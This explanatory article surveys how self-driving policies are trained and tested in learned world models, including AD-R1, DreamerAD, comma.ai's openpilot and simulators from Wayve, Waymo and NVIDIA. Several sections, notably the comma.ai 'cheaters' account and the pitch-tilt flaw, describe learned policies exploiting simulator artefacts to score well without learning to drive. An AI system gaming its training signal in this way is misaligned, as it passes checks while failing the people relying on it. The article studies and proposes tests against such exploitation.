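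Results in the paper's supplement make this explanation more plausible. When Yan and colleagues removed all the safety penalties from the final version, the policy still scored 88.5, and its collision rate was 1.8%, the same as before the reinforcement learning. A simulator that never predicted danger would have much the same effect, because no plan would receive a safety penalty. Yet training in I²-World led to a much lower score. Unless the earlier reward was to blame, I²-World must have done more than fail to predict danger. It may have missed some crashes and predicted others that would not have happened, which would penalise good plans.

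The reward could well be part of the reason. Removing only the comfort reward from the final version lowered PDMS to 87.6, and removing the rewards for progress and speed lowered it to 76.8. All these policies trained in the repaired world model, so a score below 88.1 doesn't by itself indicate optimistic bias.

Nor did better prediction of danger always produce a better policy. When half of the samples were synthetic, the model's f-IoU rose slightly, from 45.91 to 46.10, but the policy scored only 87.4, which is worse than before the training. Yan and colleagues explain that the synthetic clips simplify the physics and that too many of them make the model less accurate overall. With 10% synthetic samples, the policy scored 88.2, almost no improvement. (The 0% row in the same table combines benchmark scores for DOME with the policy result for I²-World, so it can't be used for comparison.)

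Failure clips clearly helped in this experiment, but part of the gain may have come from making the simulator more like the test. In both the clips and NAVSIM, other road users never react to the car. Yan and colleagues write that learning from imagined failures "directly translates to safer real-world behavior", but they did not test these policies in a real car.

A further test could distinguish exploitation from inaccurate rewards. The researchers could score the original policy and the 85.3 policy in both I²-World and the repaired model. If the 85.3 policy exploits flaws in I²-World, it would outscore the original policy there but not in the repaired model. If it had only trained on noisy rewards, it would show little or no gain in either.

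### A learned reward that improved driving

Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator can succeed without AD-R1's failure clips. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents CoPhy, whose world model predicts top-down maps of the road and other road users. CoPhy uses the same group-standardised advantage as AD-R1, with eight plans per group. The reward covers collisions and departures from the drivable area, both detected in the predicted maps, as well as progress, distance to others and comfort.

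This reward raised the policy's PDMS from 88.9 after imitation to 90.7. The no-collision score improved from 98.3 to 98.9 and progress from 83.2 to 85.0. A second reward, which measures how well a plan matches a language-based description of the driving situation, gave a PDMS of 90.2 by itself, and the two together gave 91.4.

How the world model was trained may explain why this policy didn't get worse. In each training step, Wu and colleagues randomly select one of the planner's candidate paths and compare the model's predicted map with a reference map generated for that path. The model therefore also learns about paths that nobody drove, some of them probably unsafe. AD-R1 uses failure clips for the same purpose. But CoPhy doesn't include a version whose world model learned only from human drivers' paths, so this explanation remains untested.

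Wu and colleagues also freeze the world model while the policy trains, because they expect training to collapse if the two change together. The planner and the world model share part of their network. If training on the reward could change the shared part, it could raise the reward by altering the prediction while leaving the plan as dangerous as before.

The number of prediction steps made little difference. Over a fixed four seconds, the policy scored 90.8 with one step, 91.4 with two and 91.2 with four. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors build up over four steps, but the 0.2-point drop from two steps to four could easily be chance.

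### Keeping exploration close to human driving

In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to keep training away from situations in which the world model is likely to be wrong. They say world models trained on near-expert driving tend to hallucinate when a path departs far from it. They start with Epona, a model that both generates driving video and plans a path. For each scene, they take a fixed collection of 8,192 paths and keep only those that, after four seconds, end within 10 metres lengthwise and 5 metres sideways of the human driver's position, with a heading within 20 degrees of the driver's. From these they choose 256 with varied sideways positions.

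These limits exclude many dangerous plans, but also some that could prevent an accident. Braking by 1.25 metres per second squared more than the human did leaves the car $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.25 \times 4^2 = 10$ metres behind the human's position after four seconds. Any harder braking exceeds the limit, and emergency braking is several times harder. The policy can therefore practise hard braking only in scenes where the human driver also slowed down.

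Another network computes the reward from the world model's internal predictions and the planned path. It learned from scores that NAVSIM's own simulator gave to the selected paths, so it could learn that a path is dangerous even if the world model's prediction leaves out the obstacle. AD-R1 has no such correction, because its reward function treats the predicted scene as accurate.

DreamerAD raised Epona's score from 85.1 to 87.7 on NAVSIM v2, which adds checks such as traffic lights and lane keeping. The policy made slightly less progress but had fewer collisions. Yang and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing plans during training, which produced jagged or discontinuous paths. They think such paths increase the world model's hallucinations. The policies trained in these ways scored 86.6 and 87.0, less than with smooth paths but more than before training. Worse exploration reduced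 the gain but did not cause a fall like the one in AD-R1.

Epona normally generates each frame in 100 steps, and its predictions become badly blurred when it uses only one. Training with one-step predictions from the original model still raised the score to 86.4, which is further evidence that the reward network can make up for prediction errors. DreamerAD's results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the reward depends entirely on the predicted scene.

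None of these comparisons changes the 10-metre, 5-metre and 20-degree limits, so it is unclear how much those limits contribute. NAVSIM is also a less independent check here than it is for AD-R1, because the reward network learned from NAVSIM scores. If the policy had learned to exploit a flaw in NAVSIM's scoring, its test score would rise too.

Staying close to human driving also doesn't guarantee safety. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of paths for ones that almost matched the human driver's but scored zero on NAVSIM v2, for example because they led to a collision. In 85.8% of their training samples, they found at least one such path that was on average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human's. Paths this close can easily fall within DreamerAD's limits, so the policy still depends on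 the reward network to detect the danger.

Zhang and colleagues train on these failures without using a world model to score them. Their method, NegWAM, still trains the policy to imitate the human path, but adds a loss when the policy's plan comes too close to a known failure. If the failure is 0.8 metres from the human path, the loss applies within 0.72 metres of the failure, so it doesn't push the policy away from the human path. The policy can't earn a false reward from a vanishing pedestrian, because each failure's score is fixed before training. NAVSIM's errors can still affect which paths count as failures.

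Zhang and colleagues report that NegWAM scored 40.4 on a difficult set of NAVSIM v2 scenes, about 4% higher in relative terms than the best comparable method. It also scored 30.6 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark it hadn't trained on, compared with 27.2 for DriveWAM, a similar model.

They chose a fixed set of paths partly because their own policy explored so little. When it generated eight plans for the same scene, the plans were on average only 2 centimetres apart. Such a policy would rarely find a simulator error through random sampling, but it would also learn almost nothing from reinforcement learning, since all eight plans would lead to nearly the same outcome.

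## A deployed case: comma.ai's openpilot

comma.ai trains driving policies in simulators and ships them to customers, so its experience extends to ordinary cars on public roads. The company sells a $999 device with cameras and a computer that fits on the windscreen of an existing car. Its open-source software, openpilot, steers the car and on many models also controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. comma.ai has openly described how its policies learned to cheat in a simulator. That simulator was a reconstruction simulator, and the company has since replaced it with a learned one.

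### Why recordings alone were not enough

comma.ai first tried to train a steering policy by having it imitate recorded drives. The company's founder George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that the car drove for about ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane. Such a model can make very small errors on held-out recordings. But in a recording, its mistakes have no effect on the next image, whereas on the road each mistake moves the car and changes what the camera sees next.

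Suppose a policy makes five decisions a second, and each pushes the car sideways by a random amount, typically 2 centimetres. If nothing corrects these errors, the car is typically $2\sqrt{300} \approx 35$ centimetres off its line after a minute. A constant bias of half a centimetre per decision would add another 1.5 metres. A policy that removes a tenth of the car's current offset at every decision would typically keep the random error below 5 centimetres and limit the bias to 5 centimetres.

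A policy learns little about making such corrections from recordings. A driver who is 10 centimetres from the middle of the lane will most likely continue straight ahead, and a policy that imitates people will do the same. comma.ai therefore uses on-policy training, in which the policy deviates from the recorded path in a simulator and learns to return to it.

### Cheating in the reprojection simulator

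comma.ai calls its older simulator a reprojection simulator. It takes a frame of recorded video, estimates how far away each point is, and redraws the frame as if the camera had been somewhere else. An early version simply warped the image as though the whole scene lay flat on the road. The policy's target was always the path that the human driver had taken.

Redrawing a frame leaves artefacts, such as distorted shapes and badly filled gaps. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) reports that these artefacts vary with the car's displacement from the recorded path. An undistorted image means the car is exactly where the human driver was, while the direction and amount of any distortion show which way the car has strayed and how far. The policy can therefore work out the target action from the distortion alone, without learning where the lane is.

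Real camera images don't have these distortions, so a policy that relies on them drives on the road as if the car were always on the ideal path, and never steers back to it. comma.ai ran into this problem while developing the steering policy it first offered to users in March 2021, and called such policies cheaters. They drove well in the simulator but failed to recover from their mistakes on the road.

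Comma.ai decided that removing the artefacts would be too hard, so it tried to hide them from the policy. It trained a vision network on ordinary, unwarped recordings, which contain no artefacts to exploit. This network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the scene. Tests showed that the features still contained information about how an image had been warped, so the company added a penalty on the amount of information they carried. It then froze the vision network and trained a second network in the simulator, with only those features as input. The resulting policy worked both in the simulator and in real cars.

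This is a good example of simulator exploitation through shortcut learning. The policies that exploited the artefacts did well in simulation and badly in reality, and once comma.ai hid the artefacts, the same kind of training produced a policy that could drive. Hiding an error from the policy tests the same explanation as repairing the simulator would, though the two are not quite equivalent. The evidence is the company's own account, which includes videos but no success rates.

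Some cheating may also have reached customers' cars. In a later release, comma.ai credited better anti-cheating methods with making the car "hug" less when driving without relying on lane lines. This suggests that earlier versions drove too close to one side of the lane, partly because of what they learned in the simulator.

In a companion post with the same title as the paper, comma.ai's autonomy team (2025) describes further limits of reprojection. Other road users don't react to the simulated car, so a neighbouring driver ignores a swerve towards her. Reflections and headlights look wrong at night. To keep the artefacts small, the company usually limited the car's displacement to less than 4 metres, which is too little for the policy to practise large changes of speed. At motorway speeds, a car driving 2 metres per second slower than the human did would reach that limit in two seconds.

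### A simulator that knows where the drive ends

The replacement is a driving world model. The 2025 version combined the image compressor from the image generator Stable Diffusion with a diffusion network that predicts how the compressed video continues. The model also has to supply the action that the policy should have taken, so Goff and colleagues added a plan head, an extra output trained on human drivers' paths to predict the path to follow.

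A plan head that received only past frames would have the same weakness as comma.ai's first steering policy. If the simulated car were half a metre too far left, the plan head would predict the most likely continuation, which is straight ahead. Future anchoring solves this by giving the world model frames from later in the same recording. These frames show where the car has to end up, so the model's video and plan both converge on that position.

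With $o_F$ for the future frames, the simulator generates the next observation from

$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}, o_F),$$

and the plan head computes a target action $a_t^*$ from the frames so far and $o_F$. In simplified form, the policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(a_t^* \mid o_{1:t}).$$

The policy doesn't receive $o_F$, so it has to use past frames alone to produce the action that a teacher chose with knowledge of the future. comma.ai also disturbs the simulated car during training with random steering errors, delays and similar noise, so that the policy practices recovering.

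Goff and colleagues kept a defence against cheating too. They add random noise to the policy's visual features, which limits how much information can get through. For $n$ features with independent Gaussian noise, the limit is at most

$$C = \frac{n}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR}) \text{ bits},$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The limit in the paper is roughly 700 bits, which would correspond, for example, to 500 features with a ratio of 6.

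Seven hundred bits is very little for describing a street scene, but the bottleneck can't block a cue that lets the policy cheat by size alone. Specifying the car's displacement to the nearest centimetre, anywhere from 4 metres left to 4 metres right, takes fewer than 10 bits. The bottleneck works because limited space favours information that reduces the training loss, and encoding simulator artefacts doesn't reduce the loss when the features are learned from real recordings. If the features were trained inside the simulator, where the cue does reduce the loss, the same bottleneck would probably let it through.

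### What an imitating policy can exploit

openpilot's policy learns by matching the plan head's targets. Unlike the reward-based training in *AD-R1*, this gives the policy no benefit when a pedestrian vanishes from the generated video, and training doesn't search for more situations in which pedestrians vanish.

The policy may still learn something dangerous in that situation. The plan head works from the same faulty frames, so its target may be to keep going, and the policy will copy that target. A policy can learn this kind of error from its training targets without discovering an exploit. Anchoring should make such errors rarer, because the human driver got through the real scene safely and the future frames show how the scene looked afterwards.

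To exploit the simulator, an imitating policy needs a cue, such as the distortions in the reprojection simulator. Schäfer, comma.ai's head of autonomy at the time, predicted in *Autonomy* that a generative simulator would have "less predictable artifacts". An artifact that appears at random is useless as a cue, so less predictable artifacts would make the simulator harder to exploit even if it made as many errors as the old one.

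Goff and colleagues report one error that depends on the car's movement. When they commanded the car to leave its path, the world model didn't simulate the deviation "to its full extent". Suppose the command is 50 centimetres to the left and the generated frame shows 40. If the plan head bases its target on the commanded position, the policy learns to make a 50-centimetre correction for a 40-centimetre deviation, which is 25% too much.

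comma.ai later changed the model in a way that should prevent this. Its world model had received the car's exact position along with the images, and the company removed the position, partly because generated images might not match it. The model now has to infer from the images where the car is, so its targets should fit what the policy sees. The remaining cost is that the policy practises smaller recoveries than its developers intended. A policy trained for reward could learn to steer too hard in a simulator that under-responds, but one that copies the plan head has no such incentive, because the plan head learned from real cars that turned as far as they were steered.

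### Do green lights leak the answer?

The model can also change the frames it generates to fit the future frames it is given. Goff and colleagues and the companion post both show traffic lights turning green for this reason. If the future frames come from beyond a junction, the car has to get through it, so the model turns the light green.

Much of this is harmless. If the light turns green and the target then changes from waiting to driving, the policy learns a correct rule. But the frame and the target have a common cause that the policy can't see. In the simulator, both the light and the target action depend on $o_F$, whereas a real traffic light doesn't depend on where the car will be in five seconds. A generated frame could therefore contain information about the right action that a real frame would not.

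For example, the model might draw a red light slightly dimmer or less sharply when the future frames require it to turn green soon. A policy could learn to keep its speed when it sees a dim red light and brake for a bright one. That would lower its loss in the simulator but be useless at a real junction, where a light may be dim because it is dirty.

The policy could be misled even without a hidden sign. If it approaches a junction faster than the human did, the simulator may turn the light green earlier to match. After many such approaches, the policy could learn that red lights tend to change in time, and brake too late for those that don't.

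These are inferences from how the simulator works. The changing lights show that the future affects the generated frames, but not that a policy has learned to use this. Henaff and colleagues found a related problem in their motorway simulator, where policies did much worse when trained with random variables inferred from the recorded future. A developer could test for a leak directly by training a small network to predict, while the light is still red, whether the car will soon move off. If it predicts better from generated frames than from real ones, the generated frames contain a cue that is missing from real frames.

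### Results in MetaDrive and on the road

Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained in the world model with one trained on recordings alone. They tested both in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator that doesn't share the world model's artefacts.

| Measure | Trained on recordings alone | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-centre tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
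| Trajectory error (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.394 |

The policy trained on recordings had about 8% less trajectory error but failed most of the driving tests. This is the problem Hotz describes. A policy can match human paths closely and still be unable to recover when its own errors move the car. A developer who chose between these two policies by trajectory error would have picked the one that can't stay in its lane.

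The MetaDrive results are good evidence against the old form of cheating. MetaDrive lacks the artefacts that the cheating policies used to find their position, so a policy that relied on them would probably have drifted there, as those policies did on the road. But 24 passes in 24 tests are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. The lane-centre and lane-change tests also don't measure how the policy behaves at a red light or behind a stopped car.

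The researchers then collected two months of driving data from 500 openpilot users. Drivers had openpilot engaged for 52.49% of the distance with the policy trained in the world model and 48.10% with the policy trained in the reprojection simulator. The policies controlled only the steering. A conventional adaptive cruise control system set the speed, so anything a policy had learned about traffic lights in the simulator could not affect the car's braking.

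Drivers switch off a system that keeps drifting, so these figures suggest that the new policy steers at least as acceptably as the old one. They don't measure safety. Drivers can keep openpilot for easy roads, and they may trust a smoother system in places where they shouldn't. A policy that drives pleasantly but fails to detect one stopped car a year could still have excellent engagement figures. Even a real fall in crashes would be hard to detect with 500 users, because crashes are rare.

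### From 0.10 to 0.11

comma.ai introduced the world model into its product in two main steps. Version 0.10, which *0.10.0 Release* dates to 21 August 2025, used it only as a teacher. As comma.ai explains in *openpilot 0.10*, the world model's plans replaced those of a hand-written planning program, while the video still came from the reprojection simulator. The traffic lights in these frames changed when they really had changed, so a leak through generated lights was not yet possible. The old artefacts, on the other hand, were still there.

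This version also changed speed control in Experimental mode, where the trained policy controls the speed. Starting with 0.10, the policy learned to do this from the world model's plans. In Chill mode, a conventional program still followed the car ahead, using a network's estimate of that car's position.

comma.ai made two changes before the policy could train on generated video. It enlarged the world model from 500 million to 1 billion parameters and trained it on about 2.2 million one-minute recordings, five times as many as before. Then, as *openpilot 0.10.3* describes, it changed the training noise so that every rollout starts on the recorded path instead of somewhere to the side. This was needed because a world model starts from real frames, which exist only for the path the human drove. A reprojection simulator can start a rollout off that path by redrawing the first frame.

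Version 0.11 was the first whose driving policy trained on both video and plans from the world model. It was released on 17 March 2026, according to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot*. In *openpilot 0.11*, the company says that, to its knowledge, this was the first robotics agent "fully trained in a learned simulation" and shipped to real users. "Fully" needs qualifying, because a separate vision network still learns outside the world model's rollouts to recognise things such as lane lines, road edges and the car ahead.

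The simulator for 0.11 has 2 billion parameters. It receives two seconds of past video and one second of future video from a recording, and generates up to seven seconds in between, at five frames a second. To improve action following, comma.ai uses classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes each prediction with and without its conditioning and exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}), \qquad w = 2.$$

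The company's plots compare the car's movement in the generated video with the commanded movement, and guidance brings the two much closer together.

The main improvement for drivers was in how the policy chose its speed. The reprojection simulator could show only small departures from the human driver's speed, so earlier policies had few examples of slowing down or speeding up to a sensible speed. When comma.ai started the new policy at various speeds on an empty simulated motorway, it settled on one speed much more decisively than older policies did. Users of the development version also began to prefer Experimental mode to the conventional cruise control, which is encouraging, although people who install development versions are unusually interested in new features.

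comma.ai's next release was mainly about driver monitoring, cooling and tools for testing steering. The newest version on the company's home page, *make driving chill*, is 0.11.2, dated 23 October 2026.

### Can a small policy cheat in a large simulator?

In its 0.11 announcement, comma.ai says it expects the new simulator to end the cheating because, as long as the policy "is smaller than the simulator, it won't cheat". The company connects this with the Big World Hypothesis, the idea that an agent is usually much smaller than the world it acts in and must rely on approximations.

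The reasoning behind this is sensible. The reprojection simulator distorts every scene according to the same geometric rules, so a policy can exploit the same cue in all of them. A learned simulator with 2 billion parameters probably makes more varied errors, which may depend on the weather, the traffic, the street and the random noise it started from. A small policy doesn't have the capacity to learn thousands of separate exceptions, and each would lower its loss only slightly, while learning to recognise the lane helps in every scene. The simulator should also improve as comma.ai adds data and parameters, which would leave fewer cues to find. The company shows that LPIPS scores improve with both, although those scores give little weight to small details such as a distant traffic light.

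But the policy can exploit the simulator by learning one useful regularity, without modeling all of it. How hard that regularity is to learn depends on the flaw, not on the simulator's parameter count. A rule such as "if the red light looks dim, keep going" needs very little capacity. The Doom agent in *World Models* exploited a network more than a thousand times its size.

A small policy network may even be more likely to learn a shortcut, because a cue that takes only a few weights uses less of its limited capacity than working out the shape of a bend. In openpilot, the separate vision network reduces this risk because it already provides much of the description of the road. This protection comes from separating vision from policy, so a large policy with the same vision network would benefit too.

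comma.ai itself described another exploitable flaw in September 2026, six months after the release of 0.11. Ever since the introduction of Experimental mode, the car had tended to keep whatever speed it started with on the motorway. It might drive at 55 miles per hour indefinitely on an empty road. The company traced this to pitch, the slight tilt of a car that dips its nose when it brakes. Its simulator had changed the car's speed without the matching tilt, and comma.ai says that a policy can exploit this lack of realism.

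The company doesn't explain how, but a plausible mechanism is that the policy infers the human's action from the tilt instead of from the traffic. The tilt in recorded video shows whether the human is braking or accelerating, and it could survive in the simulated frames. On the road, the tilt comes from the car's own acceleration, so a policy that follows it would keep braking or accelerating as it already was. At a steady speed there is no tilt, so the policy would hold that speed, which matches the fault that users saw.

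After comma.ai simulated realistic tilting, two of six test runs settled on a good speed, compared with none of nine before. The company calls this much better, but 15 runs are too few to be strong evidence. Even if the change had made no difference, two successes among 15 runs would both fall in the group of six 14% of the time.

comma.ai doesn't specify whether the pitch flaw affected its reprojection simulator, its learned simulator or both. The policy in 0.11 trained with random pitch noise, a measure that the company had found necessary before it understood the flaw. If the learned simulator was affected, the claim about relative size is wrong as it stands. A bigger network wouldn't have helped either, because the mistake was in the movements that comma.ai told the simulator to carry out.

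Training policies of several sizes in the same world model and then driving them in MetaDrive would test the claim. If comma.ai is right, only policies approaching the simulator's size should do well in the world model but badly in MetaDrive. The company offers no such experiment.

### Crashes and user reports

On 21 September 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into comma.ai's devices and openpilot. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes, in which three people died and eleven were injured. NHTSA's early information suggests that the cars may not have responded properly to vehicles in their lane that were stationary, moving slowly or merging.

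Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) describes one of the fatal crashes. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seats. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. The crash happened before the general release of 0.11, but according to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai had added the new policy to its development version on 19 January, so a modified version such as FrogPilot could already have included it.

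Nobody has yet established what was controlling the cars. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) cautions that a device can be powered on while openpilot isn't driving. According to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, the regulator will obtain data to verify the system's status in each crash.

Even if openpilot was in control, failing to stop for a stationary car has several possible causes unrelated to simulator exploitation. In Chill mode, a conventional program handles following and braking, so a simulator flaw need not be involved. comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control. The training data for the network that detects the car ahead also had a known weakness. Before version 0.10, comma.ai's filters discarded 78% of low-speed frames, and version 0.10 reduced that share to 52%.

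Everyday complaints are just as hard to trace to the simulator. TechRadar's reviewer found that openpilot made his Ford F-150 Lightning "ping-pong" between the sides of the lane until he adjusted it, although he went on to drive more than 1,000 miles with it. A policy that had learned the wrong corrections could cause this, but so could a delay in the truck's steering. comma.ai could distinguish these causes by running the same policy on several car models and checking whether all of them sway or only some.

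## What Wayve, Tesla, Waymo and NVIDIA report about testing in world models

comma.ai trains its policy in a world model, whereas larger companies talk mostly about testing policies in one. Simulator errors do less harm in testing than in training, but they can still decide which version of a policy a company keeps. How likely this is depends on what the simulator generates, whether other road users react to the car, and how closely simulated results agree with real driving.

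### Why the companies want generated scenes

Dangerous events are too rare to wait for in real traffic and too risky to stage there. In its press release for GAIA-2, published by Automotive World, Wayve puts the US crash rate at about one per 535,000 miles and says 0.064% of those crashes involve a tree. At these rates, a tree collision happens about once every 840 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by February 2026. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would need to drive more than four times that distance to expect one tree collision.

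Kembhavi (2025), in *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, a talk about Wayve's work, calls road driving the ultimate test but points out that it takes more miles as policies improve and visible errors become rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 535,000 miles, a developer needs about 1.6 million miles without a crash, and has to start the count again for each new version.

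Reconstruction simulators can replay a recorded scene with little compute, but they lack images of anything the recording car's sensors missed. Waymo (2026) says their images break down when the simulated route differs too much from the original. NVIDIA measured this by replaying the same paths in NuRec, its reconstruction simulator, and in OmniDreams, its video model. Near the recorded path, the two had similar FVD scores. Farther away, the NuRec video quickly became less realistic, while the OmniDreams video changed much less. A hard swerve takes the car far from the recorded path, so developers have a good reason to test swerves in a generative model.

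### Wayve's GAIA models

Wayve has presented three main versions of GAIA. The first grew from one billion to nine billion parameters during 2023, according to The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles*. Most of the other figures in the table come from *Wayve* (2026), an unofficial summary of the company's research.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training data | Intended use |
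|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1 | 2023 | 9 billion | 4,700 hours of driving in London | Training and validation |
| GAIA-2 | March 2025 | 8.4 billion | About 25 million two-second clips from the UK, US and Germany | Training and evaluation |
| GAIA-3 | December 2025 | 15 billion | About ten times as much, from nine countries | Evaluation and validation |

The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes GAIA-2, which generates up to five matching camera views at once. The model can generate a new scene, continue a recorded one, or replace part of an existing video. An engineer could use the last option to add a hazard to footage of a real street and leave the rest unchanged.

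Whether other vehicles react to the car depends on how Wayve uses the model. GAIA-1 takes video, text and the car's actions as input, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Those inputs don't include paths for other vehicles, so the model predicts how they move and could make them react to the car. In GAIA-2, an engineer can specify where other vehicles go by drawing boxes around their positions, and vehicles that follow the boxes don't react to anything. GAIA-3's World-on-Rails mode changes the car's path and keeps everything else in the scene the same.

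In World-on-Rails, a policy can't exploit drivers who give way too easily, because the other drivers don't respond to it at all. This is a reasonable approximation for an emergency that lasts a second or two, since real drivers need about a second to react. It works less well for a merge or a narrow street, where each driver's next move depends on the other's. A policy that slows down for a good reason could be hit from behind by a car that a real driver would have stopped.

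The mode also suggests that many GAIA-3 tests are altered recordings in which an engineer, not the policy, chooses the car's path. For example, Wayve could make the car drift towards the oncoming lane and check what the policy would do from there. *Wayve* describes repeatable tests built from such altered paths, and simulated side and head-on collisions.

Wayve tests closed-loop driving in a separate simulator, Ghost Gym, which reconstructs recorded scenes and updates the view as the policy drives. Engineers use it to replay situations in which a safety driver had to take over, and to check that later versions of the policy don't repeat the mistake. This is a sensible use of a simulator, but if engineers keep revising a policy until it passes the same set of replays, some passes may depend on how those scenes happen to look in Ghost Gym.

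Wayve made its strongest claim about agreement with real driving when it launched GAIA-3. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports early studies in which simulated testing "closely mirrors real-world driving results". EVMagz makes the weaker claim that simulated performance aligns more closely with results on the road, which could be true even if the two still agree poorly. James doesn't give the number of policies or drives, or the measure of agreement, so readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

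James also reports that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold, but doesn't define the term. It probably means the share of generated tests that Wayve discards as unusable. If so, the rate could have fallen from 50% to 10%, or from 5% to 1%. Fewer rejections would save work, but the accepted tests could still be wrong. For example, a check for blurred or inconsistent video would let through a sharp, consistent scene in which an approaching car brakes far too readily.

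Wayve says it compares the geometry of GAIA-3 scenes with lidar measurements, which record distances using laser pulses. This is a stronger test than visual appearance, and it could reveal a parked car that has moved or disappeared. It would be less useful for judging how traffic reacts to a manoeuvre that nobody drove, because no lidar recording of that reaction exists.

GAIA-3 can also generate versions of standard European crash-avoidance tests, such as approaching a stationary car from behind. Engineers already run these tests on tracks with dummy targets, so Wayve could compare the generated results with real ones without endangering anyone.

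It is not yet clear whether GAIA-3 is good enough for safety evaluation. James reports that Wayve is studying this with the University of Warwick in DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate generative world models for safety evaluation.

### Tesla's neural simulator

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, gave a keynote at a workshop at the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2025. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) describes the talk as Tesla's first structured technical account of the AI behind its Full Self-Driving software and robotaxis.

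The risk that a policy will exploit flaws in a neural simulator like Tesla's is greater if the company uses the simulator for reinforcement learning than if it uses it only for evaluation. A video of a policy driving through generated streets could come from either use.

Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis were operating in Austin without a safety driver. Even a good safety record there would be weak evidence about the simulator, because the record would also depend on Tesla's real driving data, its other tests and where the company chooses to operate the cars.

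### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its world model in February 2026. The company built it by training Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, further on driving so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Genie 3 generates interactive environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that most driving simulators are trained only on road data that their developers collected.

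Engineers can set the car's movements in a scene to ask what would have happened if it had driven differently. They can change the layout, including the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users, or describe the weather, time of day or a whole new scene in words. The model also converts ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded in the same place.

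The broad training lets Waymo simulate things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. These scenes are also the hardest to check, because Waymo has no lidar recordings of them to compare with the generated data. This hardly matters in a test where the car only has to stop for a roughly elephant-shaped obstacle. It matters much more if the right response depends on how the elephant moves as the car approaches.

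More ordinary scenes could cause more trouble. Waymo gives the example of simulating whether its car could safely have driven "more confidently" instead of yielding. Suppose the car waited at a narrow gap and let an oncoming driver through. In the simulation it goes first, and the oncoming driver has to slow down. If simulated drivers slow down more readily than real ones, going first will look safer than it is, and a developer who adjusts the policy after many such tests will make it too aggressive. Hu and colleagues measured this kind of overreaction in other simulators. Waymo's model may not have this flaw, but the announcement doesn't include measurements of how its simulated drivers react.

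Waymo's driving system appears to drive in a closed loop. In one clip, it avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way in a simulation that begins as a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar images. It is less clear whether the system also learns in these simulations. Waymo writes that the system masters complex scenarios in virtual worlds, which sounds like training, but it also writes that the simulations create a more rigorous safety benchmark, as they would if used for testing. The system has driven "billions of miles" in simulation, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them were in the new model, so the figure doesn't show whether the system learns there.

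The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's evidence from real roads is much stronger. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. A policy that had learned widespread bad habits in simulation would be unlikely to achieve this. But the figure covers the whole system and was published two months before the world model was announced, so it can't show that results in the new simulator are accurate. It also can't rule out a fault that appears only in rare situations.

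### NVIDIA's OmniDreams

NVIDIA has published the most detail and released the code and weights of the OmniDreams model so that other researchers can test it. OmniDreams generates only the camera images, while a separate program, AlpaSim, tracks where everything is.

At each step, the policy plans a path and AlpaSim moves the car along it. AlpaSim then supplies the road map and the positions of other road users, which the system draws as lines and boxes from each camera's viewpoint. OmniDreams turns these drawings into realistic video, guided by its recent frames and a text description of the weather and lighting. The policy receives the video and plans again.

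This separation should make it less harmful for a pedestrian to disappear from the video than in *AD-R1*, where the reward depends on the world model's own prediction. AlpaSim still has the pedestrian's position and can register a collision. The policy then gets an unfairly bad score for hitting someone it couldn't see, but it isn't rewarded for driving through her.

The protection is weaker for unusual obstacles. Engineers can add an animal or an oversized object to the first image, but AlpaSim may have no box for it. NVIDIA therefore trained a variant of OmniDreams with some boxes removed at random, so that it learned to keep objects in the scene even when they have no box. The standard single-camera model attends to only the first frame and the 24 most recent frames, or 0.8 seconds of video. If the variant has the same memory and a truck hides the animal for two seconds, the first frame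 would be the only one in the model's input that still shows the animal. The animal might not reappear, and without a box AlpaSim would have no position for it to use in detecting a collision.

NVIDIA also compared test results in OmniDreams with results in NuRec. Four policies drove for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes, and the researchers counted collisions and departures from the road. The tests in the two simulators differed only in the source of the camera images. The policies ranked in the same order in both, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls this direct evidence that the model is a faithful proxy for the real world.

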